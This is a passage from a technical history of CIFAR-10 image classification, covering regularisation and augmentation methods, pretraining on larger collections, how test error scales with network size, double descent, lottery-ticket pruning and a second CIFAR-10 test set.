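For every image and block, training draws a new α between 0 and 1, then another for the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights. At test time α is always 0.5. In a small version of the network, the second draw accounted for most of the improvement. The error was 4.27% without random mixing, 4.09% with the same α in both passes, and 3.55% with a new α for the backward pass.

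In the full network of 26.2 million parameters, Shake-Shake lowered the error from 3.58% to 2.86% without adding parameters. Training took 1,800 passes through the images, compared with 200 for the wide residual network. The version without Shake-Shake trained for just as long, so longer training doesn't explain the gain.

Three months later, DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, lowered the error of Gastaldi's network to 2.56% by hiding part of each training image. Cutout picks a random pixel, centres a 16×16 square on it and sets everything under the square to zero, which is the average colour after normalisation. Because the square sometimes covers a dog's head, the network has to learn to use the legs and the background too. DeVries and Taylor had first aimed the square at the features the network responded to most strongly,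 but random placement worked just as well. The square also had to be allowed to extend past the edge of the image, so that the network trained on some nearly complete images.

Other groups had a program design the network. In one common form of architecture search, a small neural network called the controller generates a design as a series of choices, such as which operations a repeated block should contain. The program trains a network of that design, measures its accuracy on held-back training images, and adjusts the controller so that choices leading to high accuracy become more likely. It repeats this cycle, often thousands of times. Evolutionary searches instead alter the better designs and discard the worse ones. One such search produced AmoebaNet, which reached 2.13% error in February 2018.

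Cutout contributed a lot to that result. In *AutoAugment*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2018) trained an AmoebaNet that had 3.0% error with only shifts and mirror images, and 2.1% with Cutout added. Gastaldi's hand-designed network did slightly better without Cutout, at 2.9%.

Cubuk and colleagues then used the controller method to search for augmentations. Their controller chose from 16 operations, such as rotating an image or changing its brightness, each with one of 10 strengths and one of 11 probabilities. A policy has five sub-policies of two operations each, which gives

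(16 × 10 × 11)^10 ≈ 2.9 × 10^32

possible policies. The controller sampled about 15,000. To score each one, the program trained a small wide residual network on images from a subset of 4,000 and tested it on held-back ones. The team joined the best five policies into one, which mostly changed colour and contrast. The search took about 5,000 hours on a graphics processor. The best result came from PyramidNet, a residual network that widens gradually, trained with ShakeDrop, a relative of Shake-Shake. Its error fell from 2.7% with shifts and mirror images to 2.3% with Cutout and 1.5% with AutoAugment.

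Two networks were trained with enough of these recipes to show how much changes in training alone reduced errors. The table lists the number of mistakes on the test set, and each row also uses the methods from the rows above it. The AutoAugment counts are calculated from error rates rounded to a tenth of a percent.

| Training recipe | Wide residual network, 36.5 million parameters | Two-branch residual network, 26.2 million parameters |
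|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 697 | not reported |
| Shifts and mirror images | 387 | 358 |
| Shake-Shake | not applicable | 286 |
| Cutout | 308 | 256 |
| AutoAugment | 260 | 200 |

Better training removed 63% of the wide network's mistakes and 44% of the other network's, without changing the size of either. Cubuk and colleagues also used AutoAugment to lower a small network's error from 7.7% to 4.5%. It was a 32-layer residual network, which has about 460,000 parameters with the usual layer widths.

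The contribution of the compute-heavy search is less clear. On the wide network, Cubuk and colleagues averaged 3.1% error with random policies, no better than Cutout alone, and got 2.6% with the policy their search found. *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) reports a smaller gap. Eight random policies averaged 2.81%, and two of them beat AutoAugment's policy on every network in the comparison. Perhaps most of the gain comes from using a wide variety of alterations, and less from the exact choice.

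The survey also describes the best result of this line, a 1.33% error rate from a PyramidNet with 26.2 million parameters. The network was trained with AutoAugment and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. In December 2019, *Adversarial AutoAugment* (2019) presented 1.36% as an improvement on the state of the art, although the survey's figure was already seven months old and meant three fewer errors on the test set.

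### Learning from other photographs first

By then, a network trained on outside data already held the overall record. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2018) introduced *GPipe*, software that splits a large network across several processors, and used it to train an AmoebaNet with 557 million parameters. They first trained the network on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes (pretraining). They then replaced its last layer with one for ten classes, enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to 480×480 pixels and continued training on those (fine-tuning). The error averaged 1.0% over five fine-tuning runs.

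The GPipe network was also about 20 times as large as the best networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone, so its result doesn't separate the effect of data from that of size. Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019), in *Big Transfer (BiT)*, held the network's size constant. They pretrained the same residual network, with 928 million parameters, on three collections: ImageNet, the larger ImageNet-21k, and JFT, a private Google collection. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, pretrained the Vision Transformer on the same three collections. The table gives mistakes after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10.

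| Pretraining collection | Photographs | BiT, 928 million parameters | Vision Transformer, 307 million | Vision Transformer, 632 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 249 | 214 | not reported |
| ImageNet-21k | 14 million | 109 | 84 | 73 |
| JFT | about 300 million | 63 | 62 | 50 |

Pretraining the same BiT network on more data removed about three quarters of its mistakes. But outside data did not guarantee a good result. After pretraining on ImageNet, BiT made nearly twice as many mistakes as the survey's PyramidNet, which had 1/35 as many parameters and used no outside data. GPipe's network did much better with the same ImageNet photographs, but its training differed in several ways, including the use of Cutout and much larger versions of the CIFAR-10 images. Kolesnikov and colleagues fine-tuned BiT on crops of only 128×128 pixels, and they deliberately chose the settings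 by one simple rule for all datasets instead of tuning them for each.

The Vision Transformer that set the 0.5% record has very few assumptions about images built into it. In pretraining, it cuts each 224×224-pixel photograph into 256 patches of 14×14 pixels, turns each patch into a list of 1,280 numbers, and adds a learned code for the patch's position. In each of its 32 layers, an operation called attention updates every patch's list with a weighted sum of information from all the patches, giving larger weights to those that match it best. Unlike a convolutional filter, attention lets distant parts of the image affect each other from the first layer. The network has to learn from the data that neighbouring patches are related, which is why it needs so many photographs. Its pretraining set, JFT, has 303 million, in about 18,000 classes. An automatic process labelled them, and Kolesnikov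 and colleagues estimate that about 20% of the labels are unreliable.

To adapt the network to CIFAR-10, Dosovitskiy and colleagues replaced its output layers with a single new one of 1,280 × 10 = 12,800 weights, all starting at zero. They enlarged the photographs from 32×32 to 384×384 pixels. Enlarging a photograph adds no detail, but the network then receives it as several hundred patches, each about one original pixel wide, instead of four or five. They then trained all of the network's weights for 10,000 steps of 512 images, about 100 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set. The average error over three fine-tuning runs was 0.50%. Both Google teams removed test-set images from their pretraining collections, so the networks were not tested on images they had already been trained on.

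### Two records in one list

The main steps fall into two histories, one for networks that learned from CIFAR-10 alone and one for networks that had help:

| Date | Network or method | Parameters (millions) | Outside images | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2010 | Convolutional deep belief network | not stated | 1.6 million, unlabelled | 21.1% |
| Feb 2013 | Maxout | not stated | none | 9.38% |
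| Dec 2014 | Fractional max-pooling, 100 passes | about 80 | none | 3.47% |
| May 2016 | Wide residual network | 36.5 | none | 4.00% |
| Aug 2016 | DenseNet | 25.6 | none | 3.46% |
| May 2017 | Shake-Shake | 26.2 | none | 2.86% |
| Aug 2017 | Shake-Shake with Cutout | 26.2 | none | 2.56% |
| Feb 2018 | AmoebaNet with Cutout | not stated | none | 2.13% |
| May 2018 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | not stated | none | 1.48% |
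| Nov 2018 | GPipe's AmoebaNet | 557 | 1.28 million | 1.0% |
| May 2019 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment and mixup | 26.2 | none | 1.33% |
| Dec 2019 | BiT | 928 | 300 million | 0.63% |
| Oct 2020 | Vision Transformer | 632 | 303 million | 0.50% |

The 1.33% error of May 2019 was the lowest yet from CIFAR-10 images alone, and one graphics processor was enough to train the network. In a single ranking by error, it looks like a step backwards because it comes after GPipe's 1.0%. Papers With Code 2's *Image Classification on CIFAR-10* ranks all entries together but has a column for extra data. The top three entries are marked "Yes", and the best entry without extra data is fourth, with an error of 2.0%. (The list omits both the survey's PyramidNet and the Vision Transformer.) The column is crude, since it would show the same "Yes" for a million public photographs and for 300 million private ones.

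The gains in the table divide roughly into three parts. From Maxout to DenseNet, both trained with shifts and mirror images, the error fell by a factor of 2.7, mostly through architecture. From DenseNet to the PyramidNet of 2019, it fell by a factor of 2.6 with hardly any change in network size, mostly through changes in training. Outside data and networks about 24 times as large account for the last factor of 2.7. The three factors are nearly equal, but in percentage points the gains shrink from 5.9 to 2.1 to 0.8 because each started from a lower error.

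These factors are hard to separate. PyramidNet is also a better architecture than its predecessors, so the cleanest measure of training alone is the 26.2-million-parameter network, whose error fell from 3.58% to 2.0%, a factor of 1.8. The effects of outside data and network size are even harder to separate. When pretrained only on ImageNet, the 307-million-parameter Vision Transformer made 27 more mistakes than the 86-million-parameter version, and it did better only when pretrained on the larger collections.

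### Why the published figures don't line up

In the table, the wide residual network's 4.00% is higher than Graham's 3.47% from a year and a half earlier, but Zagoruyko and Komodakis were comparing single networks, each used once. Graham's figure comes from a vote of 100 passes per image, and with a single pass his error was 4.50%. DenseNet later misclassified one fewer test image than Graham's vote and 104 fewer than his single pass. Some researchers similarly classify several crops of each test image and average the answers, which is why the GPipe team specifies that it used only one. Ensembles also make error rates hard to compare. In 2013, a group of 12 networks trained with DropConnect had an error of 9.32%, slightly lower than the 9.38% Maxout reached with one network.

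The number of training runs also matters. Gastaldi's five runs ranged from 2.72% to 2.95% and averaged 2.86%. If Gastaldi had published only the best run, the improvement from Cutout would have looked about half as large.

The error rate reported for a network can also change from one paper to the next. Zagoruyko and Komodakis's 28-layer network has an error of 4.17% with one way of normalising the colours and 4.00% (the median of five runs) with another. Huang, Liu and colleagues compare DenseNet with the 4.17% figure. Gastaldi lists the same 28-layer network at 3.8%, which Zagoruyko and Komodakis report for a single run of a larger, 40-layer network. DenseNet's lead is therefore 71, 54 or 34 photographs, depending on which figure is used.

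A record can also depend on how narrowly its authors define the category. The wide residual network beat SimpleNet's CIFAR-10 result while Hasanpour and colleagues were still preparing their SimpleNet paper. They still claimed the state of the art, but only among networks trained without zero padding or normalisation of the images.

Even careful averages leave the order near the top of the table uncertain. The Vision Transformer made 50 mistakes and BiT made 63. By the paired test, this difference is significant if BiT also made all 50 of the Vision Transformer's mistakes, but not if the two networks had no mistakes in common. Neither paper lists which photographs its network got wrong, so we can't tell whether the difference is significant.

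## How test error changes with network size, 2015 to 2021

Larger networks make fewer mistakes on CIFAR-10, but each increase in size helps less than the one before. Doubling the size of a residual network with a few hundred thousand parameters removed about a tenth of its mistakes, while doubling one with 10 million parameters removed about a thirtieth. Networks with the same number of parameters but different layer arrangements can also differ by more than a hundred mistakes.

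### Deeper networks

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) measured how the error of residual networks changes with depth in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. They trained CIFAR-10 networks that differ only in number of layers, all for the same number of steps on shifted and mirrored photographs. The last column of the table gives the slope b between each row and the one above, where error is proportional to the parameter count to the power b.

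| Layers | Parameters (millions) | Test error | Mistakes | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.27 | 8.75% | 875 | |
| 32 | 0.46 | 7.51% | 751 | −0.29 |
| 44 | 0.66 | 7.17% | 717 | −0.13 |
| 56 | 0.85 | 6.97% | 697 | −0.11 |
| 110 | 1.7 | 6.61% | 661 | −0.08 |
| 1,202 | 19.4 | 7.93% | 793 | +0.07 |

The 110-layer figure is the average of five runs. The 6.43% that other papers usually quote for this network is the best of the five. From 20 to 110 layers, the slope is

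b = ln(6.61 / 8.75) / ln(1.7 / 0.27) ≈ −0.280 / 1.840 ≈ −0.15

Using the best run instead of the average gives a slope of −0.17. At a slope of −0.15, doubling the parameters removes about 10% of the mistakes, and halving the mistakes takes more than 90 times as many parameters. The two LeNets on MNIST had a steeper slope of about −0.25.

The gains shrink quickly as layers are added, which a single slope doesn't show. Going from 20 to 32 layers removed 124 mistakes, while going from 56 to 110 removed only 36, even though it added almost five times as many parameters. Some of the smaller gains may be luck. The five runs of the 110-layer network had a standard deviation of 16 mistakes, so the difference of 20 between 44 and 56 layers is weak evidence that the deeper network is better.

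The largest network did worse than one with 32 layers. Its training had not failed, because its error on the training images was below 0.1%, about the same as for the 110-layer network. He and colleagues therefore blamed overfitting. They had given 19.4 million parameters only 50,000 photographs to learn from and used no dropout or similar method. (Very deep networks without residual connections fail differently. They have a high error even on the training images, and with 110 layers the error was above 60%.)

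Later results support the overfitting explanation. Zagoruyko and Komodakis list a 1,202-layer network with an error of 4.91% when researchers trained it with stochastic depth, which switches off randomly chosen blocks at each training step. That is 302 fewer mistakes without any additional parameters. A 110-layer network trained the same way had an error of 5.23%, so the larger network was now the better one, but eleven times as many parameters saved only 32 mistakes. (Zagoruyko and Komodakis give the 1,202-layer network 10.2 million parameters, which is also their figure for a 1,001-layer network and is probably a slip. The layer sizes add up to 19.4 million.)

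For small networks, better training can also substitute for size. *Recombination of Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) used a genetic algorithm to search for a better training schedule for the 20-layer network. The search found that the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the weights, should fall smoothly instead of in sudden drops. With the new schedule, the 20-layer network had a lower error than He's 56-layer network, which has three times as many parameters.

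### Wider networks

Zagoruyko and Komodakis doubled the width of a 40-layer residual network three times, nearly quadrupling the parameter count each time. The first doubling, from 0.6 to 2.2 million parameters, reduced the number of test errors by 152. The second reduced it by 36, and the third, to 35.7 million parameters, reduced it by 31.

Making the network shallower and wider at about the same size reduced errors more than the last doubling did. A 28-layer network with 36.5 million parameters made 417 mistakes, 49 fewer than the 40-layer network with 35.7 million. Widening the 28-layer network to 52.5 million parameters raised the count to 433, but a difference of 16 could be due to chance.

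Another experiment compared networks with 40 layers and 2.2 million parameters that differed only in how many convolutional layers each residual block contained. The error was 5.43% with two layers per block, 5.93% with four, and 6.69% with one. Moving the shortcuts therefore changed the number of mistakes by up to 126, almost as much as the first doubling of width did.

*Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) found the same two patterns, diminishing gains and a strong effect of design, on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. It varied the width of two kinds of small convolutional network. Error fell roughly as a power of the parameter count, but the points curved systematically away from the straight line that a power law gives on logarithmic axes. The slopes of the two designs also differed by far more than the variation between five training runs could explain, so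 the relationship between error and size depends on the design. A plain network with 4.7 million parameters reached 75.3% accuracy, while a MobileNetV2, a design meant for phones, reached 70.2% with 19.8 million.

### A formula for test error

One reason why the curve flattens is that a larger network can't make up for a shortage of training images. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, put this into a formula that adds a term for data, a term for size and a floor:

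s = a·n^(−α) + b·m^(−β) + c

Here n is the number of training images and m is the number of parameters. The sum s is not yet an error rate, since it grows without limit as the network or the training set shrinks, while the real error stops at the level of random guessing. A second step corrects this:

test error = ε₀ · s / √(s² + η²)

When s is much larger than η, the fraction is close to 1 and the error is close to ε₀, the error of random guessing. When s is much smaller than η, the error is almost exactly proportional to s. (The paper writes the same expression with complex numbers.) Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted the constants separately for each dataset:

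| Symbol | Meaning | Value for CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| α | how quickly error falls with more training images | 0.66 |
| β | how quickly error falls with more parameters | 0.53 |
| a | weight of the data term | 1 (fixed) |
| b | weight of the size term | 0.0587 |
| c | floor, which remains with unlimited data and size | 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| η | where the error levels off towards random guessing | 19.77 |
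| ε₀ | error of random guessing among ten classes | 0.9 |

The paper does not state the units of n and m. The constants give sensible error rates if both are fractions of the largest values in the experiment, which were the full training set and a network of about 45 million parameters.

For example, take the experiment's basic network, with 44 layers and 0.7 million parameters, trained on all the images. Then n = 1 and m = 1/64:

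- The data term is 1^(−0.66) = 1.
- The size term is 0.0587 × 64^0.53 ≈ 0.0587 × 9.06 ≈ 0.53.
- The floor is practically zero, so s ≈ 1.53.
- The test error is 0.9 × 1.53 / √(1.53² + 19.77²) ≈ 0.070, or 7.0%.

He's 44-layer network, which has nearly the same design, had a measured error of 7.17%.

With an infinitely large network, the size term vanishes and s is 1, which gives an error of 4.5%. By this formula, about 240 of the small network's roughly 700 mistakes come from its size and the rest from the limited training set. The two terms are equal at about 210,000 parameters. Below this, a network's size limits its accuracy more than the amount of data does. At about 16 million parameters, the size term has shrunk to a tenth of the data term, and further growth improves accuracy little.

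The 40-layer networks that Zagoruyko and Komodakis had trained three years earlier allow an independent check, since they played no part in the fit:

| Parameters (millions) | Error from the formula | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 7.2% | 6.85% |
| 2.2 | 5.9% | 5.33% |
| 8.9 | 5.2% | 4.97% |
| 35.7 | 4.8% | 4.66% |

The formula overestimates the error by 4% to 10% of the measured value, but it correctly predicts the flattening. Differences in training could explain the gap.

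Rosenfeld and colleagues' predictions were closer on their own data. For CIFAR-10 they trained networks of eight sizes, from about 2,700 to 45 million parameters, on six amounts of data, from 1/32 of the training set to all of it. They repeatedly fitted the formula's constants to nine tenths of these combinations and predicted the remaining tenth. Across their six image datasets, the predictions were off by less than 1% of the true error on average, with a standard deviation below 5%. For a network with a true error of 7%, the typical deviation is therefore at most 0.35 percentage points. The formula fitted equally well when they made the CIFAR-10 networks deeper instead of wider.

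Predicting the error of networks larger than any in the fit is a harder test. On ImageNet, the team fitted only networks up to 1/16 of full size and training sets up to 1/8 of the whole, then predicted the error for larger networks and training sets. The predictions deviated from the measured errors by 4.5% on average. The method fails if all the small networks still perform close to random guessing, because their errors then contain no information about the slope.

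The formula's main weakness is that its constants apply only to the team's way of training, which used constant settings and ordinary augmentation. With AutoAugment, a 32-layer network of about 460,000 parameters had already reached 4.5%, the formula's limit for an infinitely large network. The limit therefore depends more on the training method than on the photographs. In the thesis *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), Rosenfeld acknowledges the restriction to constant settings and adds that error depends on width and depth separately, not on the parameter count as such. Some newer experiments adjust the settings with size. *Memorization in image classification* (2026), for example, widens a three-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and adapts the learning rate to the width.

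The fit put the floor at practically zero, but the lowest errors it used were close to 5%, too high to reveal a floor of a few tenths of a percent. *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) fitted a different formula to pretrained networks and also got a floor of almost exactly zero for CIFAR-10. Neither fit is good evidence that a classifier could match every official label, especially where the label is wrong.

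### When a larger network does worse

Rosenfeld's formula is based on the assumption that test error never rises with network size. This was often true of neural networks, although the older view in statistics was that error must eventually rise, because a model with too many parameters starts to fit chance patterns in its training data. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014) reports that a network with one layer of 32 hidden units, about 25,000 parameters, can classify every MNIST training image correctly, and that test error kept falling as more units were added.

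In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found that as they widened networks trained on CIFAR-10 with some wrong labels, test error first fell, then rose to a peak, then fell again. The peak was at the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network is just large enough to fit its whole training set.

Their simplest series is a five-layer convolutional network with k, 2k, 4k and 8k filters in its four convolutional layers. At k = 64, it has 1,558,026 parameters and reaches over 90% accuracy with augmentation. Networks in this series count as small up to k = 51. The other main series is ResNet18, a residual network whose width they varied in the same way. They trained the networks for much longer than usual, up to 4,000 passes through the data, and did not stop when the test error was lowest.

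To add label noise, the team gave a fixed share of the training images a random wrong label before training. With 10% or 20% wrong labels, both series had a clear peak. With CIFAR-10's original labels, ResNet18's error levelled off for a while near the threshold instead of peaking. The five-layer network had no peak when the team trained it with stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting weights. It did have one when they trained it without augmentation and used Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. On CIFAR-100, both series had a peak even without added label noise.

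Nakkiran and colleagues offer an informal explanation. Suppose 5,000 of the 50,000 training images have wrong labels. A very small network can't memorise them, so it learns mostly the general pattern. A network at the threshold can just fit them all, but in essentially only one way, which distorts what it learned about the correctly labelled images. A much larger network can fit the same labels in many ways, and training tends to find one that treats the wrong labels as isolated exceptions and leaves the general pattern intact. The team could support this mathematically only for linear models, and called a full explanation for deep networks an open question.

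Augmentation moves the peak to larger networks because shifted and mirrored copies give the network more to fit. More training images do the same. The team found a range of widths at which four times as many images did not lower the test error, because the larger training set had moved the peak to just those widths. Longer training has the opposite effect, as it lets a smaller network fit the data. The number of parameters alone therefore can't tell where the peak will be, so the team defined a measure that includes the training method:

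effective model complexity = the largest n for which training on n images leaves an average training error of at most ε

They used ε = 0.1, which they describe as a rule of thumb. The critical range is where this complexity is close to the actual number of training images. Because the complexity grows during training, a single large network's test error can also fall, rise and fall again as it trains.

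Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, also found a peak in test error on an unusual MNIST task, in which networks had to tell even digits from odd ones using only ten numbers that summarise each image. Beyond the threshold, the error fell slowly as the networks grew. When the team averaged the outputs of 20 networks with different starting weights, the error in this range was nearly the same at every size. This suggests that larger networks do better past the threshold mostly because their results depend less on the random starting weights, a dependence that averaging smaller networks also reduces.

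He's 1,202-layer network is hard to reconcile with double descent. The 110-layer network already had a similarly low training error, so both should be beyond the threshold, where more parameters ought to lower test error. Nakkiran and colleagues varied width, not depth, and could not say exactly where the critical range ends, so their results neither rule out such a case nor explain it.

Researchers have since confirmed the peak but now consider it less important for ordinary training. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) found it in residual networks on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels. With augmentation, the peak came at a width somewhat below the interpolation threshold, which was at width 18, or what would be about 0.9 million parameters in a ResNet-18. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) repeated double descent experiments with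 0%, 10% and 20% wrong labels and concluded that the peak is not universal in deep learning. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows double descent in both a ResNet-18 and a linear model, so the effect isn't peculiar to neural networks.

Stopping training early usually removes the peak, as Nakkiran's team had already noted. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests this is one reason studies of how error changes with size in language models and vision transformers generally don't find one. A small CIFAR-10 network trained on the original labels with a normal schedule will probably show a flat stretch in the curve. Adding wrong labels and training to the end should produce a peak, possibly at less than a million parameters.

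### Removing weights after training

The parameter count measures the network that training started with, and a trained network may need far fewer weights. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested how many by pruning, which means deleting weights. Their procedure was:

1. Give a network random starting weights, and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete the weights closest to zero, usually 20% of those that remain.
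4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved starting values.
5. Train the smaller network, and repeat from step 3.

"The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" defines a winning ticket as a pruned network that trains at least as fast and as accurately as the original. The table lists the smallest winning tickets it reports for five networks. The numbers of remaining weights are calculated from the percentages.

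| Network | Benchmark | Weights at the start | Share left | Weights left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 300 and 100 hidden units | MNIST | 266,000 | 3.6% | 9,600 |
| Two convolutional layers | CIFAR-10 | 4.3 million | about 2% | 86,000 |
| Four convolutional layers | CIFAR-10 | 2.4 million | about 2% | 48,000 |
| Six convolutional layers | CIFAR-10 | 1.7 million | about 2% | 34,000 |
| 20-layer residual network | CIFAR-10 | 271,000 | 11.8% | 32,000 |

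The network with two convolutional layers starts with 16 times as many weights as the residual network but ends with less than three times as many. More than 99% of its weights are in fully connected layers, and most of those are unnecessary. The residual network has only one small fully connected layer and far fewer unnecessary weights.

Moderate pruning lowered the error. The MNIST network made about 30 fewer mistakes with 13.5% of its weights than with all of them. For the three plain CIFAR-10 networks, error fell by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points at the best pruning level. Pruning seems to work only partly as regularisation, because it still helped the networks when Frankle and Carbin also used dropout.

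These small networks are much harder to find than to store. Frankle and Carbin kept the same connections but replaced the saved starting weights with new random ones. On MNIST, the network then fell below its original accuracy once 21.1% of its weights (about 56,000) remained, compared with 2.9% (about 7,700) for the saved starting weights. The network therefore needed both the right connections and starting weights that suited them, and the only way to identify either was to train the full network first.

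The 9,600-weight MNIST network takes about 38 kilobytes to store its weights, at four bytes each, and at least 7 more to record which of the 266,000 positions they occupy. The full network takes about 1.1 megabytes. But producing the small network takes about 15 rounds of pruning, each removing 20% of the remaining weights and followed by another training run.

Frankle and Carbin conjecture that large networks are easier to train because they contain more subnetworks, so one is more likely to start with lucky values. They did not test this directly. They did check whether the winning weights start close to their final values. They do not, and they move further during training than the other weights. On VGG-19, a convolutional network with 20 million parameters, Frankle and Carbin confirmed another team's finding that new random starting values work as well as the saved ones until about 80%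 of the weights are removed. The saved values made a difference only beyond that point.

The method was also sensitive to the learning rate on deeper networks. At the usual rate, Frankle and Carbin found no winning tickets in the 20-layer residual network. The result in the table required a lower rate that rose gradually at the start of training. Even the unpruned network had an error of 9.5%, compared with 8.75% for He's version, which trained for more than twice as many steps.

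By 2020, Frankle and others were resetting the weights to their values after ten passes through the data instead of to the random start. With this change, Rosenfeld, Frankle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Predictability of Pruning Across Scales*, measured 4,301 pruned residual networks on CIFAR-10 and found a regular pattern. As the share of remaining weights d falls, the error stays nearly flat at first. It then rises as a power of d, and finally levels off at a high value. In the middle range, networks of different depth l and width w have about the same error if they have the same value of

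l^φ · w^ψ · d

where φ and ψ are fitted constants. Their formula for the error has five constants in total, and its predictions were off by less than 2% on average, with a standard deviation below 6%. Repeated training of the same network already causes a variation of 3.4%.

The number of weights in these networks is proportional to l · w² · d, a different combination from the one that determines error, so two networks with the same error can have different numbers of weights. Getting the fewest weights for a given error requires training a network that is more accurate than necessary and pruning it until its error rises to the target. The usual practice of pruning only while the error stays flat leaves more weights than necessary, as does starting with too large a network. The formula's estimate of the smallest possible number of weights was within 25% of the smallest number the team found.

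Even with pruning, researchers still need large networks for training. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes efficiency and scalability as open problems and reports that researchers have not agreed on a common experimental setting, which makes their results hard to compare. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the repeated training used in pruning takes little enough compute to be practical, and it can leave a researcher with a few tens of thousands of weights to examine instead of several million.

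## What the remaining errors consist of, 2018 to 2021

The record-holding models of 2020 misclassified 9 test images on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. People who checked the official test labels could not confirm at least 15 in MNIST and 54 in CIFAR-10, so doubtful labels could account for all of the models' errors and probably account for more than half. A small network misclassifies several hundred CIFAR-10 test images, and in nearly all of those cases the label is right and the network is wrong. Researchers also tested models on new images to see whether years of comparing models on the same test sets had made the published error rates misleading. Error rates rose on the new images, but the ranking of models hardly changed.

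### A second test set for CIFAR-10

For *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected about 2,000 new photographs from the web collection that CIFAR-10 came from. Every CIFAR-10 image has an exact copy in that collection, filed under a search word (the most common one for airplanes is "stealth bomber"), so they could count how often each word occurred in CIFAR-10. They kept the 25 most common words for each class, which cover more than 95% of CIFAR-10.

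One researcher took the role of Krizhevsky's students, looking at the CIFAR-10 images for each search word and then picking suitable ones from the remaining images, about 9,000 of them across all the words. A second researcher removed those that were unclear or broke the original labelling rules. The team drew a set from the rest with the same mix of search words as CIFAR-10 and removed near-copies of CIFAR-10 images. They ran no classifier on the new images until the set was complete.

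They then tested 30 models, mostly with other researchers' published code. A year later, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) added networks trained with AutoAugment. The table gives a selection. VGG networks are plain stacks of 3×3 convolutional layers.

| Network | Error on the old test set | Error on the new test set | New ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|
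| CudaConvNet, an early convolutional network | 11.5% | 22.5% | 2.0 |
| Residual, 32 layers | 7.5% | 15.1% | 2.0 |
| VGG, 15 layers | 7.0% | 15.1% | 2.2 |
| Residual, 110 layers | 6.5% | 14.8% | 2.3 |
| Small DenseNet, 0.8 million parameters | 4.5% | 12.4% | 2.8 |
| Wide residual, 28 layers | 4.1% | 10.3% | 2.5 |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 2.9% | 7.0% | 2.4 |
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment (2019) | 1.6% | 4.5% | 2.8 |

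Every model did much worse on the new photographs. Residual and VGG networks fell from about 93% accuracy to 85%, and the best model of 2018 fell from 97.1% to 93.0%. A straight line fits the 30 results well:

new accuracy = 1.62 × old accuracy − 65.5%

In terms of errors, the same line is

new error = 1.62 × old error + 3.5%

Each percentage point gained on the old test set therefore corresponded to 1.62 points on the new one. The lead of Shake-Shake with Cutout over the 32-layer residual network grew from 4.6 points to 8.1. But the ratio of their error rates fell from 2.6 to 2.2, because the constant 3.5% is proportionally larger for a network with few errors.

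Some improvements looked bigger on the new photographs. Adding Cutout to a Shake-Shake network raised accuracy by only 0.12 points on the old test set, about 12 images, but by about 1.5 points on the new one. The small DenseNet beat one version of the wide residual network by half a point on the old test set but was about a point behind it on the new one. With 2,000 new photographs, a one-point difference is only about 20 images, so this is weak evidence that small networks transfer worse.

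### Overfitting or harder photographs

One possible reason for the higher errors is overfitting to the test set. For years, researchers had kept the designs and settings that did well on the same 10,000 photographs, and some of those may have suited only these photographs. The other possibility is that the new photographs are harder. Recht and colleagues split the difference between the two error rates into three parts:

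old test error − new test error = (old test error − D) + (D − D′) + (D′ − new test error)

Here D is the error a network would have on unlimited photographs chosen the way CIFAR-10's were, and D′ is its error on unlimited photographs chosen the way the new ones were. The first bracket measures overfitting to the test set, the second measures the effect of the change in photographs, and the third is chance. Chance can't explain much, since the 95% interval on the new test set is only about ±1.2 points.

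Cross-validation gives the most direct evidence against overfitting. Recht and colleagues divided the training set into five parts and retrained three networks on four of them plus the old test set. They tested each network on the fifth part, which nobody had used for choosing designs. If the designs had suited only the old test photographs, the error should have risen. The VGG network classified between 93.5% and 94.0% of the images correctly, compared with 93.6% on the old test set, and the other two did slightly better than before.

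The team also looked for a visible difference between the two sets of photographs and found almost none. A network they trained to tell old photographs from new ones was right at most 53.1% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Adding half of the new photographs to the training set raised a VGG network's accuracy on the other half only slightly, from 84.9% to 85.1% in one trial and 85.4% in another.

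So if the photographs did change, they must have become harder to classify without looking different in any way these networks could learn. An experiment on ImageNet makes this plausible. At least ten paid workers judged whether each image showed a given class, and the researchers built three new test sets from images accepted by different shares of the workers. All three contained correctly labelled images from the same source. Compared with the original test set, accuracy fell by an average of 11.8 points on the set with the lowest acceptance rate (73%) and rose by 2.1 points on the set with the highest (93%). How readily people accept borderline images can therefore change the error rate more than several years of improvements to the networks.

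Recht and colleagues also offer a simple model of what harder photographs would do. Each network j has a skill s_j, and the difficulties of the photographs follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The network's accuracy is then

accuracy = Φ((s_j − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

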